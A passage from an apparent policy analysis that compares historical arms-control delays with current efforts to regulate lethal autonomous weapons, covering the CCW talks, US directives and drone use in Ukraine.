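| Hard to tell from the civilian version | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and biological and space technology in recent decades: almost no agreements |

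Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider badly flawed because nobody can verify it. Anti-satellite weapons fell into the same group in the 1970s, when spacecraft became able to dock with satellites and so could also wreck them. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons and failed each time. In the late-1970s talks, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

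For technologies in this group, Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do instead of what they own. A ban on destructive satellite tests is one such restriction. But other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### The cases compared

The table below compares nine cases by seven conditions drawn from these scholars' work or from the cases. The ratings describe the situation when governments made their decision. "Low utility" means the weapon or test added little, or states had a good enough alternative. "Seen in time" means rivals could notice a breach before it gave anyone a large advantage. A dash means governments never tried the delay.

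| Case | Low utility | Not yet fielded | Clear line | Few capable states | Seen in time | Time used well | No end date tied to the technology | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balloon bombing, 1899 | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Ban lapsed in 1905 without delaying anything |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Germany evaded the ban, then both sides broke it |
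| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | – | Both superpowers had two-stage bombs by 1955 |
| MIRVs, about 1970 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the test stage | – | – | Soviet Union followed within about five years |
| Nuclear test pause, 1958–61 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Soviet Union resumed, then the United States |
| Nuclear test pause since the 1990s | Yes, for experienced powers | No | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No open test by the five older powers since 1996 |
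| Biological weapons, 1969–75 | Yes, for the United States | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Lasting treaty, large Soviet violation |
| Destructive satellite tests, 2022 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No such missile test since, but the weapons remain |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Partly | At first | No | Yes | Yes | No documented use to blind soldiers in battle |

Three of these restraints led to a lasting rule or halt: the present pause in nuclear testing, the renunciation of biological weapons and the ban on blinding lasers. In all three, the main governments thought they could manage without the weapon or the tests. They also used the delay, for example to negotiate a treaty or find another way to serve the weapon's purpose.

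Verification was not necessary for delay to be valuable. Neither the biological weapons treaty nor the laser protocol has inspectors, and the biological weapons treaty remained in force despite a large Soviet violation.

Governments could also act after a weapon was already in someone's possession. An Oxford University seminar notice describes how the researcher Neil Renic distinguishes rules made before a weapon's first use in battle, rules made while it is new and in limited use, and rules made after long and wide use. The landmine ban came after wide use. Acting earlier avoids some of the long campaigning that preceded it. Watts traces the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs back to the late 1960s and early 1970s, so their supporters waited decades for a ban.

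Visibility alone was not enough to stop states from destroying satellites with missiles. The United States, China, India and Russia all did so, even though other countries can see a satellite break up. None had promised not to, and none expected much punishment. A promise may not be enough either, because others may hesitate to respond when a state breaks it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the agreement.

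The gas ban came early and had no end date, but its wording did not cover gas released from cylinders. The balloon ban was clearly worded but expired just as aerial bombing was becoming more useful.

End dates can sometimes help, though. The deadline Congress set in 1992 for ending American nuclear tests gave negotiators a reason to finish the test ban treaty.

Low utility comes closest to being a necessary condition, since none of the nine cases produced a lasting delay without it. But the naval treaties, which are not in the table, are a strong counterexample. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to stop building most new battleships for ten years, although battleships were their most important weapons. They could do this safely because they would notice a rival breaking the agreement long before the rival finished a ship.

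Delays could apparently succeed in two ways. States could give up something they did not much need, since they could then tolerate poor checks and even some cheating. They could also postpone something they valued highly, provided they could detect a breach in time to respond. The United States could have tried the second approach with the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs, but it never offered Moscow a ban that covered only tests and required no inspectors.

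### How much can nine cases prove?

The seven conditions can be present or absent in 128 combinations, and the nine cases cover at most nine of them. Low utility and good use of time are the hardest to separate, because they appear together in all three cases where restraint lasted. Using the time well may have made those restraints last. Alternatively, governments may negotiate seriously only about weapons they are ready to give up, in which case the treaty was a result of low utility and added little.

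The cases are also connected. The campaigners against lasers drew on the history of gas, and most of the later cases involve the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The nine cases therefore provide less evidence than nine unrelated ones would.

Most of the cases on the list are famous, which may distort it further. Scharre and Lamberth's own list has more than forty entries, from poisoned arrows to cluster bombs, but it covers only attempts at arms control. It omits the proposals to hold back the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs, where governments' decisions to go ahead are among the clearest examples. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this problem by starting with technologies instead of agreements, including technologies that nobody managed to control. They still find that agreements are rarest where cheating is hard to detect and inspections reveal the most.

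Restraint can also seem more likely when less famous cases are included. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an American website on military strategy, argues that across a broader range of cases, rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. The table leaves out this condition, which might matter for the cases here in which a new leader took over in Moscow or Washington.

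### Disagreements over the ratings

Scholars sometimes rate the same case differently. Scharre and Lamberth count anti-satellite weapons in the Cold War as a success for unspoken restraint, "currently threatened" by the rise of other powers. Vaynman and Volpe treat the same period as a failure because the two superpowers negotiated three times and agreed on nothing. Both descriptions are accurate, because the two countries stopped the tests, which create debris, but never limited the weapons. Which rating is more useful depends on whether the reader is concerned with debris or with weapons.

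Lasers show that a technology can be easy to recognise as military and still be hard to regulate. Vaynman and Volpe rate laser weapons as easy to distinguish from civilian lasers. But to check compliance with the 1995 protocol, inspectors would have to tell a laser built to blind soldiers from a military laser built to measure distance, which would be very hard.

A weapon's rating can also depend on the date used. Watts describes biological weapons as widely deployed when he discusses their effectiveness, but says elsewhere that few states had them in significant numbers in 1925. He describes blinding lasers as a new weapon that was hard to regulate early, which fits the failed proposals of the 1980s, but also as an undeployed weapon that states agreed to ban, which fits 1995. Both descriptions are accurate, but a scholar who can choose the date can make a case support almost any theory.

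The table has the same weakness. Someone who thought atomic bombs could do everything a hydrogen bomb could would write "yes" under low utility for the hydrogen bomb, as most of Oppenheimer's committee in effect did. The case would then count against low utility as an explanation, because the United States built the hydrogen bomb anyway. But the decision depended on the views of the president and most of his advisers, who disagreed with the committee.

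### Do states delay only what they do not want?

If delays last because the technology has little utility, a sceptic can reply that they are worthless. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states usually keep their agreements, but argued that this is often because the agreements ask little of them. A good record of compliance may show only that the parties promised to do what they would have done anyway.

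Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested whether legal commitments change states' behavior, using an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for foreign trade. States that accepted the rule mostly kept to it. But after correcting for the circumstances that led them to accept it, she found that the legal commitment itself had little effect. Her result concerns currency, not weapons, though it is hard to see why governments would comply more readily with limits on weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy argues more bluntly, ridiculing the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

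The objection is partly right. Supporters of delay should not claim credit for Britain dropping its biological weapons programme, which it did before any treaty required it to, or for most of the pledges not to destroy satellites in tests, which came from countries that had no missile capable of doing so.

The best way to see which conditions mattered is to compare the same rivals and similar weapons under different conditions. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles, but it wanted inspectors to check the freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1972 both governments still wanted missiles, but they had agreed in SALT I to limit missile launchers without using inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think better spy satellites made the difference. Vaynman and Volpe think the main reason was that the Soviet Union had moved its missiles into underground silos, so analysts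 could easily tell them from rockets for launching spacecraft. In both explanations, an agreement became possible because cheating became easier to see.

This comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had also caught up with the United States in the meantime, and a state that is behind has less reason to accept a freeze. The contrast between battleships and aircraft has less of this problem. The same governments were negotiating in the same period and valued both weapons, but they limited battleships, which they could monitor, and not aircraft.

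The evidence is still better for limits on existing weapons than for delays of new ones. The best evidence for delays comes from divided governments. The US Army had just awarded a contract for its blinding laser when the defence secretary cancelled the laser. The US Air Force wanted to keep testing its anti-satellite missile when Congress stopped the tests. In these cases, a ban or the prospect of one gave the weapon's opponents inside the government an advantage.

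Delay seems most useful for weapons that militaries want but do not consider vital, such as blinding lasers. Delaying a weapon nobody wants prevents nothing, and if every major power considers a weapon vital, none will wait unless it can watch the others very closely.

### When waiting pays

A simple inequality shows how the conditions work together. It is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the quantities precisely. Waiting pays if

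*pH* > *qL* + *C*

Here *p* is how much waiting raises the chance of a lasting rule, and *H* is the harm the rule would prevent. On the other side, *q* is the chance that a rival exploits the wait, *L* is the resulting loss, and *C* is the benefit the state forgoes by not having the weapon while it waits.

Suppose that *p* is 0.2, *H* is 100, *L* is 80 and *C* is 5. The expected gain from waiting, *pH*, is 20. Subtracting the forgone benefit, *C*, leaves 15, and dividing that by the possible loss, *L*, gives about 0.19. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that a rival exploits the delay is below about 19 percent.

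The variable *p* is how much waiting raises the chance of reaching a lasting rule. If governments had a 70 percent chance without waiting and a 90 percent chance with it, *p* would be 0.2. A clear line and a small number of capable states both raise *p* because they make a rule easier to agree on. Using the time to negotiate also raises it, while an end date that coincides with the technology's arrival lowers it.

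The objection that states delay only technologies they do not want mostly concerns *H*. If armies would have gone without a weapon anyway, a rule against it prevents hardly any harm, however well they obey it. Low utility reduces *L* and *C*, so waiting sacrifices less, but it can also reduce *H* so far that waiting has no benefit.

Being able to detect a breach in time lowers *q*, because a rival is less likely to cheat if it expects to be caught. It also lowers *L*, because a state that notices early can start catching up. Keeping laboratories and test sites ready lowers *L* too, though it costs money and may make the rival suspicious. *C* is smallest before a weapon enters service, when no plans depend on it yet.

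Small changes in these numbers can reverse the answer. If early warning cuts *L* from 80 to 20, waiting is worthwhile even when *q*, the chance that a rival exploits the delay, is as high as 74 percent. But if *L* stays at 80 and *p* is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the limit on *q* drops to about 6 percent. At a *p* of 0.05, waiting is never worthwhile. *p* is the hardest quantity to estimate from history, for the reasons Downs and his colleagues gave.

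When waiting carries little military risk, as with the proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, a small chance of a lasting ban (*p*) is enough to justify it. If *L* was 5 and *C* was 1, with *H* still at 100, a 7 percent chance would have justified waiting even if Moscow was certain to take advantage of the delay.

The inequality treats *p* and *q* as independent, but a secretive and hostile rival makes a rule less likely and exploitation more likely. It also omits what a government can learn by waiting. The United States, for example, could have held back its MIRVs until the SALT talks ended.

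Who gains and who loses from a delay also matters. The whole world may gain from avoiding the harm, while the state that waits bears most of the loss and the forgone benefit. If that state counts only a quarter of the harm of 100 as its own, its expected gain in the first example drops from 20 to 5. That is no more than the benefit forgone, so the state will refuse to wait even if no rival would exploit the pause. A joint delay reduces this problem because each state also gains from its rival's restraint.

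## How far have autonomous weapons already been deployed and regulated?

Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire without a person approving each shot, so governments can no longer delay autonomous weapons as a whole. Which weapons they could still delay depends on how they define the term. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, covers only weapons that choose and attack their own targets once activated, but people often use the term for machines that do much less. Just Security's *The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul* warns that confusing these categories can lead to dangerous oversights when armies deploy the weapons.

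| Type | Who chooses the target | Examples | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic defences | The machine, by speed, course and similar signs | Phalanx, Trophy | Routine for decades |
| Drones that guide themselves at the end | A pilot | Ukrainian attack drones with guidance modules | Common in Ukraine |
| Weapons that search an area | The machine | Harpy, Kargu-2, V2U | Established against radars, disputed against people |
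| Targeting software | A person, from the software's suggestions | Maven, Lavender | Routine in several armies |

### Automatic defences

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects fast objects coming towards the ship, identifies which are threats, fires, and checks whether it has hit them. A missile flying just above the waves may leave only seconds to react, too little time for a sailor to judge each shot. Israel's Trophy system protects tanks from rockets in much the same way. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least thirty countries with defences of this kind in 2015.

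Automatic defences make mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The US Army kept the Patriot, and no major government has tried to ban such defences, which mostly shoot at missiles and work under a crew's supervision.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, jamming has been the main reason for giving drones more autonomy. A pilot steers a small attack drone by the video it sends back, and jammers near the target often cut the link in the last few hundred metres. So engineers add a small computer to the drone. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the computer tracks the target's image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

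Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That year the Pentagon paid Auterion to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. Russia has put similar technology on its Lancet drones. Both armies also control many drones through long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed and keep the pilot in control to the end. Both seem to have wanted drones that hit their targets, whether or not the drones were autonomous.

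A person still picks the target in these attacks. The experts' report that CCW governments adopted in September 2026 excludes weapons when the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. A treaty with the same exclusion would not cover the most common military use of autonomy in Ukraine. However, a drone that can recognise a tank well enough to follow it already has much of the capability required to search for one.

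### Weapons that search for targets

Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then dives at the source. China, India, South Korea and Turkey bought it. No operator chooses which radar it hits, so it fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and it has been on sale for about thirty years. But radars are easy to recognise by their signals and are nearly always military, whereas a weapon that targets soldiers or trucks has to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

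The evidence for such attacks is weaker. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used armed drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020. It said the weapons' programming gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". It did not establish that any drone had selected its own target or that the Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack.

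In Ukraine the makers of the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* in 2023 that it had attacked targets on its own, though only on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. The Ukrainian company Swarmer has supplied software that lets several drones coordinate which one strikes and when, but a person authorises the attack.

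The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions growing alarm at the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but does not identify particular attacks. Such attacks are hard to confirm because many drones can fly with or without a pilot, and the wreckage rarely shows which mode was used. Manufacturers also benefit from saying that their drones work autonomously, while an army accused of an unlawful killing has reason to say that a soldier was in control. Some drones have probably killed people whom no human selected, but there is no well-documented case, and the public evidence does not show that armies routinely use drones this way.

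### Software that recommends targets

Targeting software has probably affected far more strikes than search weapons have, though it has no weapon attached. The American system Maven picks out possible targets in satellite and drone images. An American official said in 2024 that such software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. By 2025, Ukrainian officials were saying that their Avengers software spotted about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week.

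People formally make the targeting decisions, but how much thought they give each one is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a military system that rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but if the officers are right, human review did little to check its output.

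CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system. This would close a gap, but it would also cover software that armies already use every day. In June 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger role, according to Life.ru's account of a Bloomberg report.

### The moratorium that Heyns proposed

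In 2013, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked each state to declare a national moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics" until governments had agreed on a framework for them. He wanted the moratorium to cover at least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use, but did not list research.

Heyns accepted that robots might be more accurate than soldiers and would not kill out of fear or revenge. But he doubted that anyone could be held responsible for what the robots did, thought they might make wars easier to start, and objected to letting a machine decide that a person should die. He also argued that governments had to act before armies and manufacturers had invested too much to stop.

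Britain spoke against a moratorium when the UN Human Rights Council discussed the report, and no state is known to have declared one in the form Heyns proposed. The closest equivalent was a Pentagon directive already in place since 2012. Human Rights Watch called it in effect the world's first moratorium on these weapons, because for up to ten years it generally allowed only systems that deliver non-lethal force. That description overstated the restriction, since senior officials could approve exceptions.

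### Thirteen years of talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up autonomous weapons in November 2013 and held informal meetings on them from 2014 to 2016. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met almost every year since 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons. In 2023 they asked the experts for the "elements" of an instrument, without saying whether it would be binding.

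Progress in the talks was slow. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors them, reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* that the parties cut their 2025 annual meeting from three days to one and finished in 31 minutes. But support for negotiations was growing. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards them. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition.

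The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the fullest account of them. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon's 2012 definition does. Under the elements, states should keep such weapons under a responsible human command, limit the kinds of target, the area and the length of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against operators trusting the machine too readily.

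The Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of existing law. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The experts included neither ban, although the second had wide support.

### The October vote and the November mandate

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, including China's. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

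The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a voluntary document. Jurist reports that during the CCW conference the following month, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. That is still a large majority of the convention's 128 parties.

Governments arrived in Geneva on 16 November with incompatible plans on autonomous weapons. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the committee handling the subject, had tried to find a compromise.

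| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Under the adopted mandate, the experts have two years to draft an instrument by consensus. It must set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how states should implement them. The experts will also consider whether that law needs developing and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They first meet on 1 March 2027 and report to the parties in 2028.

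This goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts now have to write the instrument itself. But the parties have not promised to adopt it, or to hold back any weapon in the meantime. The experts must also agree on their recommendation by consensus, so a state that opposed a protocol in 2026 can oppose one again in 2028.

### What governments and campaigners want

The United States argued before the conference that states could start applying a non-binding document without waiting for parliaments to ratify it, and could update it as technology changed. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is good, but a voluntary document is easiest to abandon in a war, when states are most tempted to drop human control.

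Russia says existing law is enough. In November it also objected to the conference's rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It defines these weapons so narrowly that it would give up little under such a ban. The definition covers only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started, and few commanders would want those.

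Most of western Europe supports negotiations on autonomous weapons. France and Germany have favoured banning those that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the rest. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on the talks to the CCW, and France and Germany were among its 44 sponsors. Britain, Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine did not sponsor it. Britain has long argued that existing law is sufficient.

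The ICRC called the November result a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots had wanted a protocol within a year and said delaying binding rules put civilians at risk. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems about right, given how little the United States and Russia would accept.

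### National rules and plans

The United States has the most detailed national policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, replaced the 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some systems, including supervised defences for bases and ships, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, found that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits.

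On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

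Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that, according to an internal memo of 30 November, the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own branch. People steer many of the drones by remote control, so the command is not in itself a decision to let machines choose targets. It will, however, give autonomy a senior officer to argue for it in budget disputes.

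Other national policies are looser. Britain said in 2022 that it opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Japan said in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement, but it preferred effective rules that the leading military powers would join over binding rules that they might not join. Neither policy rules out weapons with a good deal of autonomy.

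### Did the talks delay any weapon?

No government is publicly known to have cancelled or postponed an autonomous weapon because of the talks in Geneva. This is unsurprising, since none promised to wait while the talks went on. In the nuclear test pauses, by contrast, states stopped a specific activity, testing, while they negotiated.

The slowdowns that did occur have other explanations. The Pentagon set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years through its Replicator programme. It had only hundreds by the deadline, mainly because of production and technical problems. The American requirement for senior review may have discouraged some projects, but the Pentagon introduced it in 2012, before the talks began. Commanders also have their own reasons for caution, since a drone that selects the wrong target may attack their own troops.

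Meanwhile, jamming in Ukraine led engineers to make weapons more autonomous, and cheap chips made this affordable. The Dutch government, whose ambassador chaired the group of experts from 2024 to 2026, wrote in a briefing that the talks began with "a concern of the future" that became "a topic of today". Agreement on the elements came thirteen years after Heyns's report and more than four years into a war in which both sides were building these weapons.

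The talks may still have had some influence that is hard to see. They gave governments a shared vocabulary and made it awkward for a state to say openly that machines should decide whom to kill. Almost every government now talks about human control or judgement, though some would probably have adopted this language anyway to reassure their own soldiers and voters.

A pause would have been easiest in 2013, when hardly any army would have had to give anything up. It is now too late to delay automatic defences or drones that guide themselves at the end of an attack, and armies use targeting software so widely that governments could at most restrict how officers rely on it. Governments could still delay weapons that search a wide area for people or vehicles, which armies do not yet seem to use in large numbers, and weapons that keep learning after launch, which makes them hard to predict. The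 two bans that the ICRC wanted in the elements would cover many of these weapons, but neither would cover a drone that targeted only empty vehicles and behaved predictably.

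## Do the conditions hold for autonomous and AI-enabled weapons?

Autonomous weapons as a single category meet almost none of the seven conditions that made delay valuable. A few narrower targets for delay meet more of them, and the best candidate is a rule that people must make any decision to launch nuclear weapons.

### Why the broad category does badly

Military demand is the biggest obstacle. Crootof calls autonomous weapons uniquely effective in places where a person could not survive and in fights too fast for human reactions. Fibre-optic cables are an alternative to autonomy where jamming is the problem, but they limit a drone's range, and each drone still needs its own pilot. An army short of soldiers could gain a great deal if one person could launch fifty drones that find their own targets. Armed forces have also used autonomous ship defences and anti-radar weapons for decades,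 so a ban on the whole category would take away weapons they rely on.

It is also hard to draw a clear line between supervised and autonomous drones, because the only difference can be a single step in their software. Suppose a drone's camera feeds pictures to a small processor, where a program marks anything that looks like a tank and gives each match a confidence score. The supervised version sends the marked picture to an operator and waits for approval, while the autonomous version attacks once the score passes a set level. The airframe, explosive and recognition program can be identical. Engineers could remove the waiting step from thousands of drones with one update, although making the drones attack only the right things would take far more work.

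An inspector could check such a drone's range, payload, sensors and processor speed. This would rule out some drones, since a drone that cannot process images cannot use a camera to search for targets. But it would not show whether the software waits for a person to approve an attack. Reading the code would help only briefly because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, the army could change it after the inspectors left.

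In the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's model of cheating, an agreement saved the two sides 20 and a successful cheater gained 50. If a secret programme had a 40 percent chance of success in each period, the other side would have to be certain of detecting it. Above 40 percent, no inspection would be good enough, and an update to drones already in service would succeed almost every time.

But the cheater's gain may be much smaller than 50. If both armies have supervised drones and one breaches the agreement, the other can install a similar update within days or weeks. If the gain falls below 20, the agreement in this example can hold without inspection. A promise to keep a person in control may therefore be more stable between two well-equipped armies than between an army with drones and one without.

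Many actors could build autonomous weapons, and their number is growing. In a 2015 open letter cited in Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, more than 3,000 AI and robotics experts warned that these weapons would "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". Phones and hobby drones have since made small cameras, motors and processors cheap enough to lose in an attack. Civilian companies do most AI research, and the results spread quickly. Lamberth and Scharre report that open versions of the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. A drone needs much simpler software than these models, and anyone can download programs that recognise vehicles. A treaty among the ten largest military powers would leave out many states and armed groups that could build a crude autonomous weapon.

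Governments have discussed these weapons since 2013, but they have made poor use of the time because nobody stopped building them during the talks. The remaining condition, that a restraint should not expire just as the technology matures, could become a problem later. People who object that the machines are not yet reliable are in effect proposing a delay that ends when the machines improve. Captain Crozier's five-year limit on the balloon ban had the same weakness. The objection that no machine should ever decide to kill a person would still apply however reliable the machines became, but fewer governments accept it.

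### Is the laser ban a good precedent?

Human Rights Watch sees five parallels between autonomous weapons and blinding lasers. One is moral revulsion, which it connects to the Martens Clause, a provision dating from 1899 that protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" where no specific rule applies. Both weapons endanger civilians and could spread to repressive governments and armed groups. Lawyers disagreed about whether existing law covered them. In both cases, governments feared that a ban would harm useful technology, though the laser protocol did not restrict laser rangefinders or laser eye surgery.

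The argument that the weapons will spread is the most persuasive of these because it appeals to the self-interest of strong states. Experts convened by the Red Cross in 1991 thought rich countries would keep blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this prospect helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

Crootof drew on her own study of past bans and Watts's to list twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. She found that only one, the engagement of campaign groups, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. By contrast, when states banned blinding lasers, they knew exactly what the weapon did and gave up little, because dazzlers could often do the same job.

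Human Rights Watch had conceded that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, but concluded that this difference made a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that the organization had not considered how the difference would affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. She is right that urgency and feasibility are separate questions. If a weapon is revolutionary, a rule against it could prevent more harm, but a state that keeps the rule while its rival cheats also loses more.

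Part of the dispute is about definitions. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Crootof wrote the same month that armies were already using autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch meant weapons without "meaningful human control", and Crootof meant any weapon that can select and attack targets independently. The narrower definition makes it easier to argue that armies have not yet fielded the weapon, but it also makes a ban's scope harder to define because governments disagree on how much control is meaningful.

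Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) argues that delegates put military considerations aside in 1995 because the humanitarian case was overwhelming, and could do so again. But the American delegation could do that fairly easily, since senior Pentagon officials saw no military requirement for the weapon. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on Just Security, questions whether the laser ban was wise, because the law now forbids blinding a soldier with a laser but allows burning him to death with one. The writer worries that bans on particular technologies depend on the science of their time. A ban based on the failings of today's software could indeed forbid a weapon that had become safer than the alternatives.

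Eleven more years of talks have brought a broad ban no closer, which supports the doubts Crootof expressed in 2015. But she also wrote that states may agree to regulate autonomous weapons even if they will not ban them, and she proposed a framework treaty with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability. The laser protocol was narrow, so it is a better precedent for banning one kind of autonomous weapon than for banning all of them.

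### Would waiting cost civilian lives?

Supporters of autonomy argue that delaying it could lead to civilian deaths. Besides the advantages that Heyns conceded, they point out that a machine has no life to protect, so a designer can make it hold its fire in uncertain cases. If autonomous weapons spare civilians, the lives saved are part of the benefit a state gives up by waiting.

Critics reply that the technology itself lacks the judgement to separate lawful from unlawful targets, however carefully commanders use it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies this as their main objection. Human Rights Watch gives the examples of fighters who blend in with civilians and wounded soldiers who are no longer fighting.

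No public study seems to compare civilian deaths from autonomous attacks with those from similar attacks under human control. The best figures from Ukraine measure how often drones hit what their pilots aimed at. Better aim spares bystanders when the pilot has chosen the right target, but makes a mistaken choice more deadly. A ban on weapons that search for people would also not restrict the guidance software that improves aim.

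A more accurate weapon could still increase total harm if it made attacks cheaper. If autonomy halved civilian deaths per strike but armies carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

The humanitarian argument is a strong objection to banning all autonomy, because such a ban would remove the guns that protect ships' crews from missiles. It is a much weaker objection to delaying weapons that target people, because nobody has shown that these do better than soldiers. Governments could collect the missing evidence during a delay by testing recognition software on recorded scenes and comparing its errors with soldiers'. Heyns's proposed moratorium covered testing, so it might have prevented some of this work.

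### Four narrower targets

The table applies five of the conditions to narrower targets as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out good use of time and the absence of a badly timed end date, because those can only be judged once a restraint exists, and so far one exists only for nuclear launch decisions.

| Target | Low utility | Not yet fielded | Clear line | Few capable states | Breach seen in time | Closest past case |
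| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons that target people | Disputed | Mostly | Partly | No | No | Blinding lasers |
| Systems with unpredictable effects | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | No | Biological weapons |
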